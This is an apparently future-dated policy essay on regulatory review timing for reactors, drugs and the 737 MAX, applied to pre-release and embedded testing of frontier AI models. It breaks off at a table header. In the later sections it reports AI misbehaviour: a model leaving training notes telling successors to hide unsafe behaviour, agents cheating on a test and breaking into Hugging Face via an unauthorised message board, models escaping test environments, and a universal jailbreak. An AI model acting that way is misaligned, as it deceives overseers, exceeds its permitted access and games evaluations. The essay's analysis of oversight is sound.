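A regulator can begin a review before the application arrives. NuScale started talking to the NRC in 2008 and applied at the end of 2016, so the agency had been discussing the reactor for eight years when the official 42-month review began. Frontier model testers could likewise do much of their work before a developer finishes training, if the developer lets them.

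### What happens before an NRC application

Pre-application engagement usually begins with meetings in which the company explains its design and NRC staff point out what will be hard to approve. This phase is voluntary, but the NRC sets its schedules on the assumption that the company and the staff have settled the main policy and technical questions before the application arrives, according to the agency's 2016 report on design certification.

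A company can also send the staff a gap analysis, which lists the places where its design departs from the usual ways of meeting the rules. NuScale sent one in July 2012, more than four years before it applied.

The company can describe a new feature or method of calculation in a topical report, a document on a single subject that the staff review and approve separately. Mitsubishi submitted 12 of these in the 18 months before it applied for certification of the US-APWR.

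Near the end of this early review, NRC staff may conduct a readiness assessment to look for gaps in the draft application. At NuScale in September 2016, they listed 85 items that might have stopped the NRC from accepting the application, according to Atomic Insights. NuScale filed a response to every item with its application three months later.

The NRC then conducts an acceptance review, during which it can refuse the application. Without that power, the earlier steps would be little more than advice.

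### The refused application and the unfinished one

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) and its parent company first applied for certification of the APR1400 in December 2013. The NRC refused the application on 19 December because it was incomplete. KHNP then worked with NRC staff on the weaknesses the staff had found, and the staff audited its preparations. KHNP applied again in December 2014, and the NRC accepted the new version in March 2015. The review was on schedule when the NRC published its 2016 report, although KHNP was having some trouble answering questions on time.

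The refusal delayed KHNP by a year, but the delay was probably worthwhile. The NRC had accepted AREVA's and Mitsubishi's applications under the older, looser standard, and both reviews ran for more than seven years without finishing. But the APR1400 is a weak test of the method, because its design was based on the already certified System 80+ and the NRC's staff thought the review might be a best case.

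NuScale had far more time with the NRC before applying and paid about $12 million in fees for it. The NRC said in 2022 that the talks had improved its staff's understanding of the design and settled some key issues. But when NuScale applied, its piping was still unfinished and a part in its emergency valves was untested.

So eight years of talks could not replace tests that NuScale had not run. The company's answers to the 85 gaps were good enough to get the application accepted, which suggests a readiness check is better at finding missing documents than unfinished engineering.

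Other long reviews also followed early talks. The NRC began its pre-application review of the ESBWR in April 2002, more than three years before the application, and that design still took the longest to certify. The company that became AREVA planned meetings and topical reports on the US EPR from 2005. When the NRC accepted the application in 2008, it warned of three difficult technical areas, which did not include the digital controls that later stalled the review.

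### Counting the earlier years

The NRC's headline durations exclude this earlier phase. The table below adds it for three designs, starting from the first date on record.

| Design | Earlier start | Application | End point | Headline duration | With the earlier phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBWR | April 2002, pre-application review | August 2005 | Certified September 2014 | 109 months | 149 months |
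| NuScale US600 | 2008, first talks | December 2016 | Final safety evaluation, August 2020 | 44 months | 140 to 151 months |
| APR1400 (plan) | December 2013, refused application | December 2014 | Planned certification, April 2019 | 52 months | 64 months |

The NuScale total is a range because the month in 2008 is unclear, and the APR1400 total leaves out any talks before the first application.

The pre-application phase accounts for about 70 percent of the time NuScale spent with the NRC, but only about a sixth of the fees the company expected to pay. NEI's cost table includes pre-application work in its fees but not in its durations. Dividing the ESBWR's $68.2 million by NEI's 9.1 years gives about $7.5 million a year. Counting from April 2002, to include the pre-application period, gives about $5.5 million a year.

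The 18-month safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant also followed earlier talks. A regulator can make its reviews look shorter by moving work to before the application, without anyone getting a decision sooner. The early work is still worth doing if it prevents later delays, because a company can change a design much more cheaply before writing 12,000 pages of documentation about it.

### What testers could do before a model is ready

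Testers and developers could agree on access before a review begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators settle their rights to see systems, information and staff at that stage, so that a developer can't restrict access after a worrying finding. It also says that security measures such as background checks and escorted access may slow a review. Background checks that a developer completed a month earlier would not use up any of a one-week testing window.

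Much of the work on test suites can also be done without the model. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used and planted errors in them. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 people with PhDs answered them to set a baseline score. All of this could have happened before GPT-5 existed, and the questions can be reused on later models until they become too easy or leak.

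Developers can also share their own evidence early. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI only had to update its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project.

Testers can measure some abilities only with a version of the model that has no safeguards. GPT-5 with its safeguards on refused every prompt in SecureBio's tests of longer biology tasks. SecureBio could measure its ability on these tasks only because OpenAI also supplied a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse.

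Starting on an early checkpoint would shorten the developer's wait the most. In the worked example of a critical path, a team that found nothing serious needed 21 working days, 16 of them for running existing behaviour tests and then designing and piloting a new experiment. If the team did those 16 days of work on an early checkpoint, the developer would have to wait only seven days with a finished model: five for the team to run everything again, including a time-horizon measurement, and two for it to write the report. The whole job would take 23 days instead of 21 because the team would run some tests twice. If the team found a problem early, the developer could work on it before training ended.

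An early start matters most for this kind of new experiment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with only brief access to a model can't design robust tests or draw out its full ability, so they have little confidence in their results.

Early access is still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders seldom got a model more than a few weeks before launch and rarely, if ever, saw even basic documents about its training. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 before its 2025 launch are still one of the best cases, and every 2026 testing window with a published length was eight days or shorter.

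METR has done longer assessments in 2026 that were not tied to a particular launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It worked on a second assessment, at Anthropic, from August to October. METR (2026) thinks such periodic assessments are much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned models than a review at each launch. Periodic assessments lead towards year-round access, a bigger change than starting a launch review early.

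### When the tested version is not the released one

Early findings can be wrong by launch day. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5, one dated 13 July with safeguards and a helpful-only one dated 26 July. On a set of questions about human pathogens, the 13 July version scored 53.7 percent and the 26 July version scored 42.9 percent. Their scores on two other sets were almost the same.

The 13 days between the two versions probably don't explain the gap. OpenAI's o3 also scored 12 points higher on the pathogen questions than its helpful-only version. Changing how a model responds to dangerous requests can apparently affect how well it answers questions, so a helpful-only model is a useful but imperfect stand-in for the released one.

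The mismatch was more serious with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to check was wrongly configured, so UK AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak its own testing campaigns had identified.

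Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The complaint is fair. UK AISI probably needed a working copy of the final version more than it needed time, since retrying a known attack should take much less than the six hours it took to invent.

NuScale's valves caused the same problem on a larger scale, because NuScale changed the design after the NRC had formed its early understanding of it. In 2022 the agency proposed that applicants list, when they apply, every design change that could affect an earlier decision and every remaining test. The staff would then decide how much each change mattered for safety and spend little extra time on the minor ones.

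Developers could give testers a similar list. Both sides would first need to know exactly which version the testers had examined. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores AI companies on whether an outsider can match the model on sale to a published safety evaluation. A label such as "latest" doesn't help, because the company can change the model it refers to.

With a precise label for each version, the two sides could agree on retest rules before testing starts. For example:

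| What changed after testing | What testers run again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The developer trained the model further | A short, fixed set of tests on both versions, then full tests wherever the scores differ by more than an agreed amount |
| The developer changed the filters around the model | Attacks on the safeguards, starting with those that worked before |
| The developer fixed a problem that testers had found | The test that found the problem, and the short fixed set |
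| The developer gave the model new tools | Tests of tasks on which the tools could help |

A low agreed limit on score changes would trigger full tests after almost every model change, while a high one would miss gradual improvement. The two versions of GPT-5 that SecureBio tested differed by more than five points on two of its five question sets, and by more than three points on three. A model may also behave differently without any change in its scores, so the short set of tests should include a few behaviour tests.

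The rules would also have to delay the launch until any retest is finished. If a developer changes the model two days before launch and the retest takes five days, the launch should wait at least three more days. Otherwise the developer could break the rules just by running late.

### Capture and secrecy

Early work brings reviewers closer to the company, and they may come to see things from its side, a risk known as capture. Staff who have spent years advising on a design may not want to reject it. NuScale also paid for the 43,000 hours that NRC staff spent on its reactor before the company applied.

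The NRC's record is mostly reassuring about the risk that early contact leads to capture. After years of contact, it told AREVA that its digital controls were not good enough, and it sent the APR1400 application back. But NRC staff had known NuScale's reactor for a decade when they closed their last open item, and the ACRS, a separate committee, raised the main boron problem. That doesn't prove capture, since the staff had asked about boron first, but it is a good reason to have a second reviewer who did not take part in the early talks. A testing group could ask different people to test the final model, though most groups are so small that this would be expensive.

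AI testers are in a weaker position than the NRC because developers can stop inviting them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar American organizations did get access. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI's earlier findings had led to changes in Anthropic's defences. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected American organizations, so the decision doesn't look like a punishment for criticism. But a tester that depends on invitations still has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

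Secrecy is harder to solve. An unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and each extra week of outside access adds to the risk of a leak. Developers therefore ask testers to sign confidentiality agreements. Evaluators who do narrow reviews for Anthropic, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

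METR's two longer projects in 2026 show how much company redactions can vary. In its spring report, METR could say that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic cut far more from METR's autumn report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help rivals go faster, which would increase the risks.

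His second argument is plausible for research methods but much weaker for safety faults that testers find in an early checkpoint. If a developer fixes such a fault before launch, the public may never hear of it, even though other developers could be training models with the same fault. A developer could agree in advance to let testers describe fixed faults after launch, without giving details that would help an attacker.

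## What deadlines do to the safety of approvals

A fixed deadline can end a review before the reviewers are satisfied, however early the review starts. The best evidence on how this affects safety comes from medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of new drugs under review deadlines, and researchers can check which ones later had safety problems. There are only a few cases for aircraft and reactors, but the records show in more detail how problems got through review.

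### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers. In return, the agency promised to approve or reject nine in ten applications on time. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug and six months for a priority drug, usually one that improves significantly on existing treatments. The standard limit fell to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA kept missing these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

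*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved earlier or later. In the original article, 14 percent of the first group later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of the second group.

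The FDA first replied that its deadlines were "guidelines" that managers were allowed to miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It then found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter acknowledged them but said the FDA's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion stood. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected figures, which also include newer data. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

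Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If five of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 10 percent and 7 percent, so a few wrong dates could have changed the result a lot.

In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approval was unusually unlikely in the sixth month. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it,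 though the drop after the new deadline was not statistically clear.

They then looked at later problems among 337 drugs approved after 1992, though the analysis of safety alerts covered only 247. They adjusted for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The ranges below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline, compared with others | 95 percent range |
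|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last weeks of a review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. The evidence for this was weaker among drugs approved just before the deadline, where the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The researchers did not test whether missing committee reviews or hurried labels caused the later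 problems.

### Studies that found little harm

*Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) examines drugs launched in the United States between 1992 and 2002. After accounting for factors such as a drug's novelty and the delay between its foreign and US launches, it finds no association between the length of the FDA's review and the number of serious adverse events. It argues that many serious side effects are too rare to show up in trials before approval, so the FDA should do more to monitor drugs already on sale.

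Mary Olson of Tulane University found that faster drug reviews were associated with more serious adverse reactions, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. She argued that people should weigh this risk against the drugs' benefits.

Neither study directly contradicts the deadline finding, because a short review is not always rushed. Reviewers may approve a simple drug in five months without pressure, while a difficult one may still have open questions in its tenth month. The average speed of review could therefore be harmless even if approvals in the last two months before a deadline are risky.

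FDA officials tested the deadline claim more directly in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which looked for factors in the review record that predicted later safety problems. Priority drugs and drugs approved with a boxed warning had more of these problems, but other easily counted information generally predicted little. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid most such problems with the data they currently receive. The officials were assessing their own agency, and one of them, Clark Nardinelli, had also signed the FDA's 2008 criticism of Carpenter's data.

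A JAMA study published the same year found evidence to the contrary. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32 percent of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 had a later safety event, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Approval near the deadline was one of the features associated with a higher rate. Most of the events were new warnings, and only three were withdrawals.

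Drug approvals clearly bunch before deadlines. There is more likely than not a moderate link between this bunching and later safety problems, but its size is very uncertain. Even if the link is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

### Rushing without a legal deadline

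Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that almost 19 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the share of an average month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before Lunar New Year. None of these agencies had a formal year-end quota, as far as the researchers knew, and their official time limits differed. The researchers think reviewers were trying to finish pending work before a break.

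In the United States, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than similar drugs approved in other months. Drugs due for a decision in December did not have more reports, which suggests that companies were not saving their riskiest drugs for a month when reviewers were distracted. Because widely used drugs can generate many reports even if they are safe, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market, and the December increase remained.

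They also roughly estimated the deaths involved. The US and EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and other drugs average about 1,200 reports each. A 20 percent increase would add about 18,500 reports, and about 7.6 percent of American reports are deaths, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. The calculation assumes that the drug caused every extra death reported, which nobody can check, so the estimate is useful mainly as a sign that small changes in how carefully drugs are reviewed could matter.

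A reviewer can reject a drug before Christmas as easily as approve it, so Cohen and colleagues also asked why the rush produces approvals. They answered that people notice an approval at once and count it as output, while harm from a bad one may take years to appear. If the agency rejects a drug, the company objects immediately, and nobody sees the injuries the rejection prevented.

### The 737 MAX

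The FAA had no statutory deadline for certifying the 737 MAX, but Boeing was in a hurry. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its narrow-body jet with engines that burned much less fuel. The next July American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and Boeing launched the MAX a month later. Putting new engines on an existing aircraft was quicker than designing a new one. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. House transportation committee investigators, who published their final report in September 2020, found that Boeing managers had kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

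The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, the engines tended to push it up further. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS was originally designed to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, one from a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and one showing high acceleration. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

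In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After that, a false reading from a single sensor could make the software push the nose down hard, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents explaining the change to MCAS. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had presented MCAS to the agency as a small modification of an existing system, so the FAA gave it little attention. As the FAA became more comfortable with the system, it delegated more of the remaining work to Boeing's authorised employees.

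The committee also found that some Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf knew about a 2012 simulator result but did not report it to the agency. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 survey of employees in that role, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

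The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS either. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the FAA's training group to leave it out. The group believed the system activated only in rare high-speed conditions, and agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

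On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on 10 March 2019 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. The repaired software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and lets the pilots overpower it. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

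A longer review would probably not have caught the problem with MCAS. Certifying the MAX took 62 months and 110,000 FAA hours, and Boeing changed MCAS about a year before the FAA issued the certificate. With another year, the certification engineers would still have been reading an analysis that gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 thought the FAA would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if its technical staff had known the full details. That would have forced Boeing to explain in writing why one sensor was enough.

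Boeing's shorter schedule may still have mattered. If the company had been in less of a hurry and had less to lose from simulator training, it would have had fewer reasons to describe MCAS as a minor change.

Even with better information after the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It knew that one bad sensor could set off MCAS, and in December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots while Boeing rewrote the software, but the second crash came before Boeing had finished.

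Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features such as software that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical system. It also approves each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and these employees' managers can face penalties for interfering with them. These requirements bear directly on what went wrong with MCAS, but they don't set a minimum length for a review.

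The same law set a deadline of 27 December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system in its cockpit. The smallest and largest MAX models lacked one, and Boeing missed the deadline for both. Congress lifted the restriction that month and required some smaller safety improvements instead. Keeping the deadline would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit or give up the two models, and legislators were not willing to impose that.

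### An 18-month limit for reactors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. In it, he accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of prolonging reviews to earn hourly fees and of guarding against remote risks without considering the downsides. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. The deadlines run from the first required step, and the NRC can pause them only if the applicant fails to do its part.

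The NRC must also put fixed caps on the hourly fees it can recover. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency must pay for further work from other funds, so pursuing questions late in a review can cost it money. The FDA faced a similar penalty, but it risked losing fees across its whole drug programme, whereas the NRC would lose money on the late review itself.

The order requires rules that let a "reasonably diligent applicant" complete the process successfully in time. That makes sense for an applicant with a sound design, but AREVA worked for years on the US EPR and still could not show that its digital controls were safe. Under the new rules, the NRC might have to refuse a similar reactor at 18 months, and it is unclear whether it would.

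TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming was the first large test of faster review, though the company applied before the order existed. The NRC had planned to take 27 months. On 1 December it announced that its staff had finished their safety evaluation a month ahead of an already shortened schedule (NRC, 2025). The official in charge thanked TerraPower for answering questions promptly.

| Step | Date | Months since filing |
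|---|---|---|
| TerraPower files the application | March 2024 | 0 |
| The NRC accepts it | May 2024 | 2 |
| Staff finish the environmental review | October 2025 | 19 |
| Staff finish the safety evaluation | December 2025 | 21 |
| The commissioners authorise the permit | March 2026 | 24 |

The headline figure of about 18 months runs from acceptance to the end of the staff's technical work. The commissioners' decision came 24 months after filing and 22 months after acceptance, so even this quick review would have missed the order's limit. The review also covered only part of what the limit covers, because NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit and TerraPower needs a separate operating licence before it can run the plant. The permit does not certify the design for use elsewhere, so the 18 months are not directly comparable with NuScale's 42.

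The order also changes who checks the staff's work. The advisory committee (ACRS) must shrink to the legal minimum and concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC must also streamline its public hearings as part of a general rewrite of its rules, with final rules due by 23 November 2026. Kemmerer had an early version of both changes. The committee reviewed the novel parts of the application, and the commissioners held a shortened version of the hearing that the law requires before a construction permit.

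Limiting a review to novel issues could save a lot of time, but reviewers could easily have left the boron problem in NuScale's design off the list. Engineers have known about boron dilution for decades, and the danger came from how several parts of an unusual reactor worked together.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, objected to the Kemmerer decision. Edwin Lyman, a physicist there, complained that the design had no conventional containment building and relied on other barriers to hold in radioactive material. The NRC's staff had put off the final judgement on those barriers until the operating-licence stage. Lyman argued that if the NRC then found them inadequate, adding a containment building to a finished plant would be impractical.

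NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell has criticised the agency's loss of staff. The order calls for staff cuts but allows teams that license new reactors to grow. The Kemmerer review supports his concern, because it used about a third more resources per month than the NRC had planned. An agency with fewer people can commit those extra resources to one favoured application, but it would have trouble doing so for ten at once.

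The NRC says it has not lowered its standard. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, described the Kemmerer decision as timely and "grounded in a rigorous and independent safety review". The public record gives no strong reason to doubt that for this permit. The staff finished early, so the deadline did not cut their review short. But an early finish is poor evidence of what they would do if a serious question were still open a week before the deadline.

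Researchers won't be able to measure the effect of the reactor deadlines as they did for drug deadlines. Suppose hurried reviews tripled the chance of severe core damage, from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 for each year a reactor runs. Twenty such reactors operating for 20 years would still have about a 1 percent chance of such an accident, so a clean record would be little evidence that the deadlines were harmless. It would be more useful to count the questions that the NRC leaves open when it issues a permit, and how many of them later lead to a change in the plant.

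### Where the open questions go

Questions can remain unanswered when a review deadline arrives. Reviewers with the power to refuse an application can do so until the applicant answers them, as the NRC did with the first APR1400 application.

Reviewers facing a deadline often approve a product with questions still unresolved. For a drug, the uncertainty usually affects the label, which may carry a weak warning or the wrong dose until injuries lead the FDA to change it. For a reactor, the reviewers attach a condition to the approval or leave the question to a later licence. The NRC left the design of NuScale's shielding wall to future builders, and some questions about Kemmerer's containment to the operating licence.

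Postponing a question is reasonable if a later reviewer can still say no without excessive expense. Changing a building costs much more than changing a drawing, and the 2025 order makes late changes harder still by directing the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction is under way. An agency that has to decide sooner, and has more difficulty reversing its decision later, needs to be more willing to refuse at the start.

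Cohen and colleagues suggested a "holding tank" for drugs approved in the December rush, where regulators would review them again in January before they went on sale. Something similar could work for reactors if the second review came before construction, and for aircraft if it came before the first delivery.

Boeing's schedule for the 737 MAX and its promise to Southwest gave it reasons to play down MCAS. The FAA engineers who could have refused approval, postponed it or attached conditions had not heard about the problem.

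AI testers cannot refuse approval, so a question they have no time to answer is dropped unless they publish it. Apollo did this for Opus 4.6, reporting that its tests supported no conclusion. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a test the NSA did not finish in time would have the same effect as a test the model passed.

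## Evaluators placed inside the developer all year round

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff. The work starts before a model is finished and continues after release, so there is less to do in the last week before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer host a team of these evaluators. By early December Anthropic had one team in place, and OpenAI had agreed to four narrower pilots.

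### From a training run to a launch

Before a three-month training run, for example, embedded evaluators could read the developer's plan and ask what the training will reward. A model rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to fool them, and the developer can change the reward most easily before the run begins. The evaluators and the developer could also agree on which checkpoints to save and which results would stop the run.

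During the training run, the evaluators could test a checkpoint every week or so and compare it with the previous one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that told its future versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester with only the finished model might miss such a habit if later training had taught the model to conceal it. An evaluator with the checkpoints can find out when the habit began and what the training was rewarding at the time.

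Developers often use a new model internally well before they release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise in this period, for example if a model tries to sabotage its successor. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluators can't learn either by testing the model alone. The argument is sound, though Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper.

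A launch decision would then rest mostly on existing evidence. The evaluators would spend a few days checking that the final version behaved like the checkpoints they knew. They would give the decision-maker a list of the faults found during training, the developer's fixes and the open questions. They could also report whether the company had followed its own safety policy. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he wants them to check this at the level of "nuts and bolts", because companies that promise each other to slow down need a way to verify the promise.

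After launch, the same people would see incident reports and updates. They would not have to learn from customers that a model had changed.

### What investigators learned after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated alongside Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, and both published reports on 26 August.

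METR's report described about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

A launch test could hardly have produced these findings. The attack happened inside OpenAI during development, so a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it. It also involved hundreds of agents working together, while METR's time-horizon tests, for example, score a model on one task at a time. The investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning, which only OpenAI could supply.

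They also knew that an attack had happened and roughly where to look, which embedded evaluators usually would not. OpenAI's own staff, who had more access than any outsider, needed a week after the attack ended to connect it with their agents. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the message board while it was filling up, or they might have missed it because they were reviewing something else.

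Evaluators working inside the developers would have had plenty of material to review. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure yet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. METR's proposed method for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

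### Inspectors at reactors, aircraft factories and banks

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI developers. Government staff also watch nuclear plants and aircraft makers up close.

| | NRC resident inspectors | FAA staff overseeing delegated work | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The whole plant, with the same immediate access as regular employees | The manufacturer's records, its factories and the findings of its authorised employees | Almost any internal record, including risk reports |
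| Whom they report to | An NRC regional office | The FAA | The Federal Reserve or another bank regulator |
| What their agency can stop | The reactor | The delegation, or certificates for individual aircraft | A banking practice, a merger or the bank's growth |

A resident inspector normally reports problems rather than shutting a reactor down. The NRC can order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Plant owners therefore have good reason to fix the problems an inspector reports.

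The NRC and the FAA use people on site in addition to approvals. Resident inspectors watch plants that the NRC has already licensed, and the FAA's overseers supervise work on designs that still need a type certificate. Banking is closer to AI because regulators do not approve most new financial products before banks sell them, so they have to rely more on continuing examination.

On-site inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel top of the reactor vessel, down to its thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were based at the plant. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on a set of trades in 2012, when one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank.

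### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is a weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's. The accord is voluntary, and a company could probably satisfy it with an auditor who visited once a year.

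Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Developer and evaluator | Staff and period | What they examine | Main limits |
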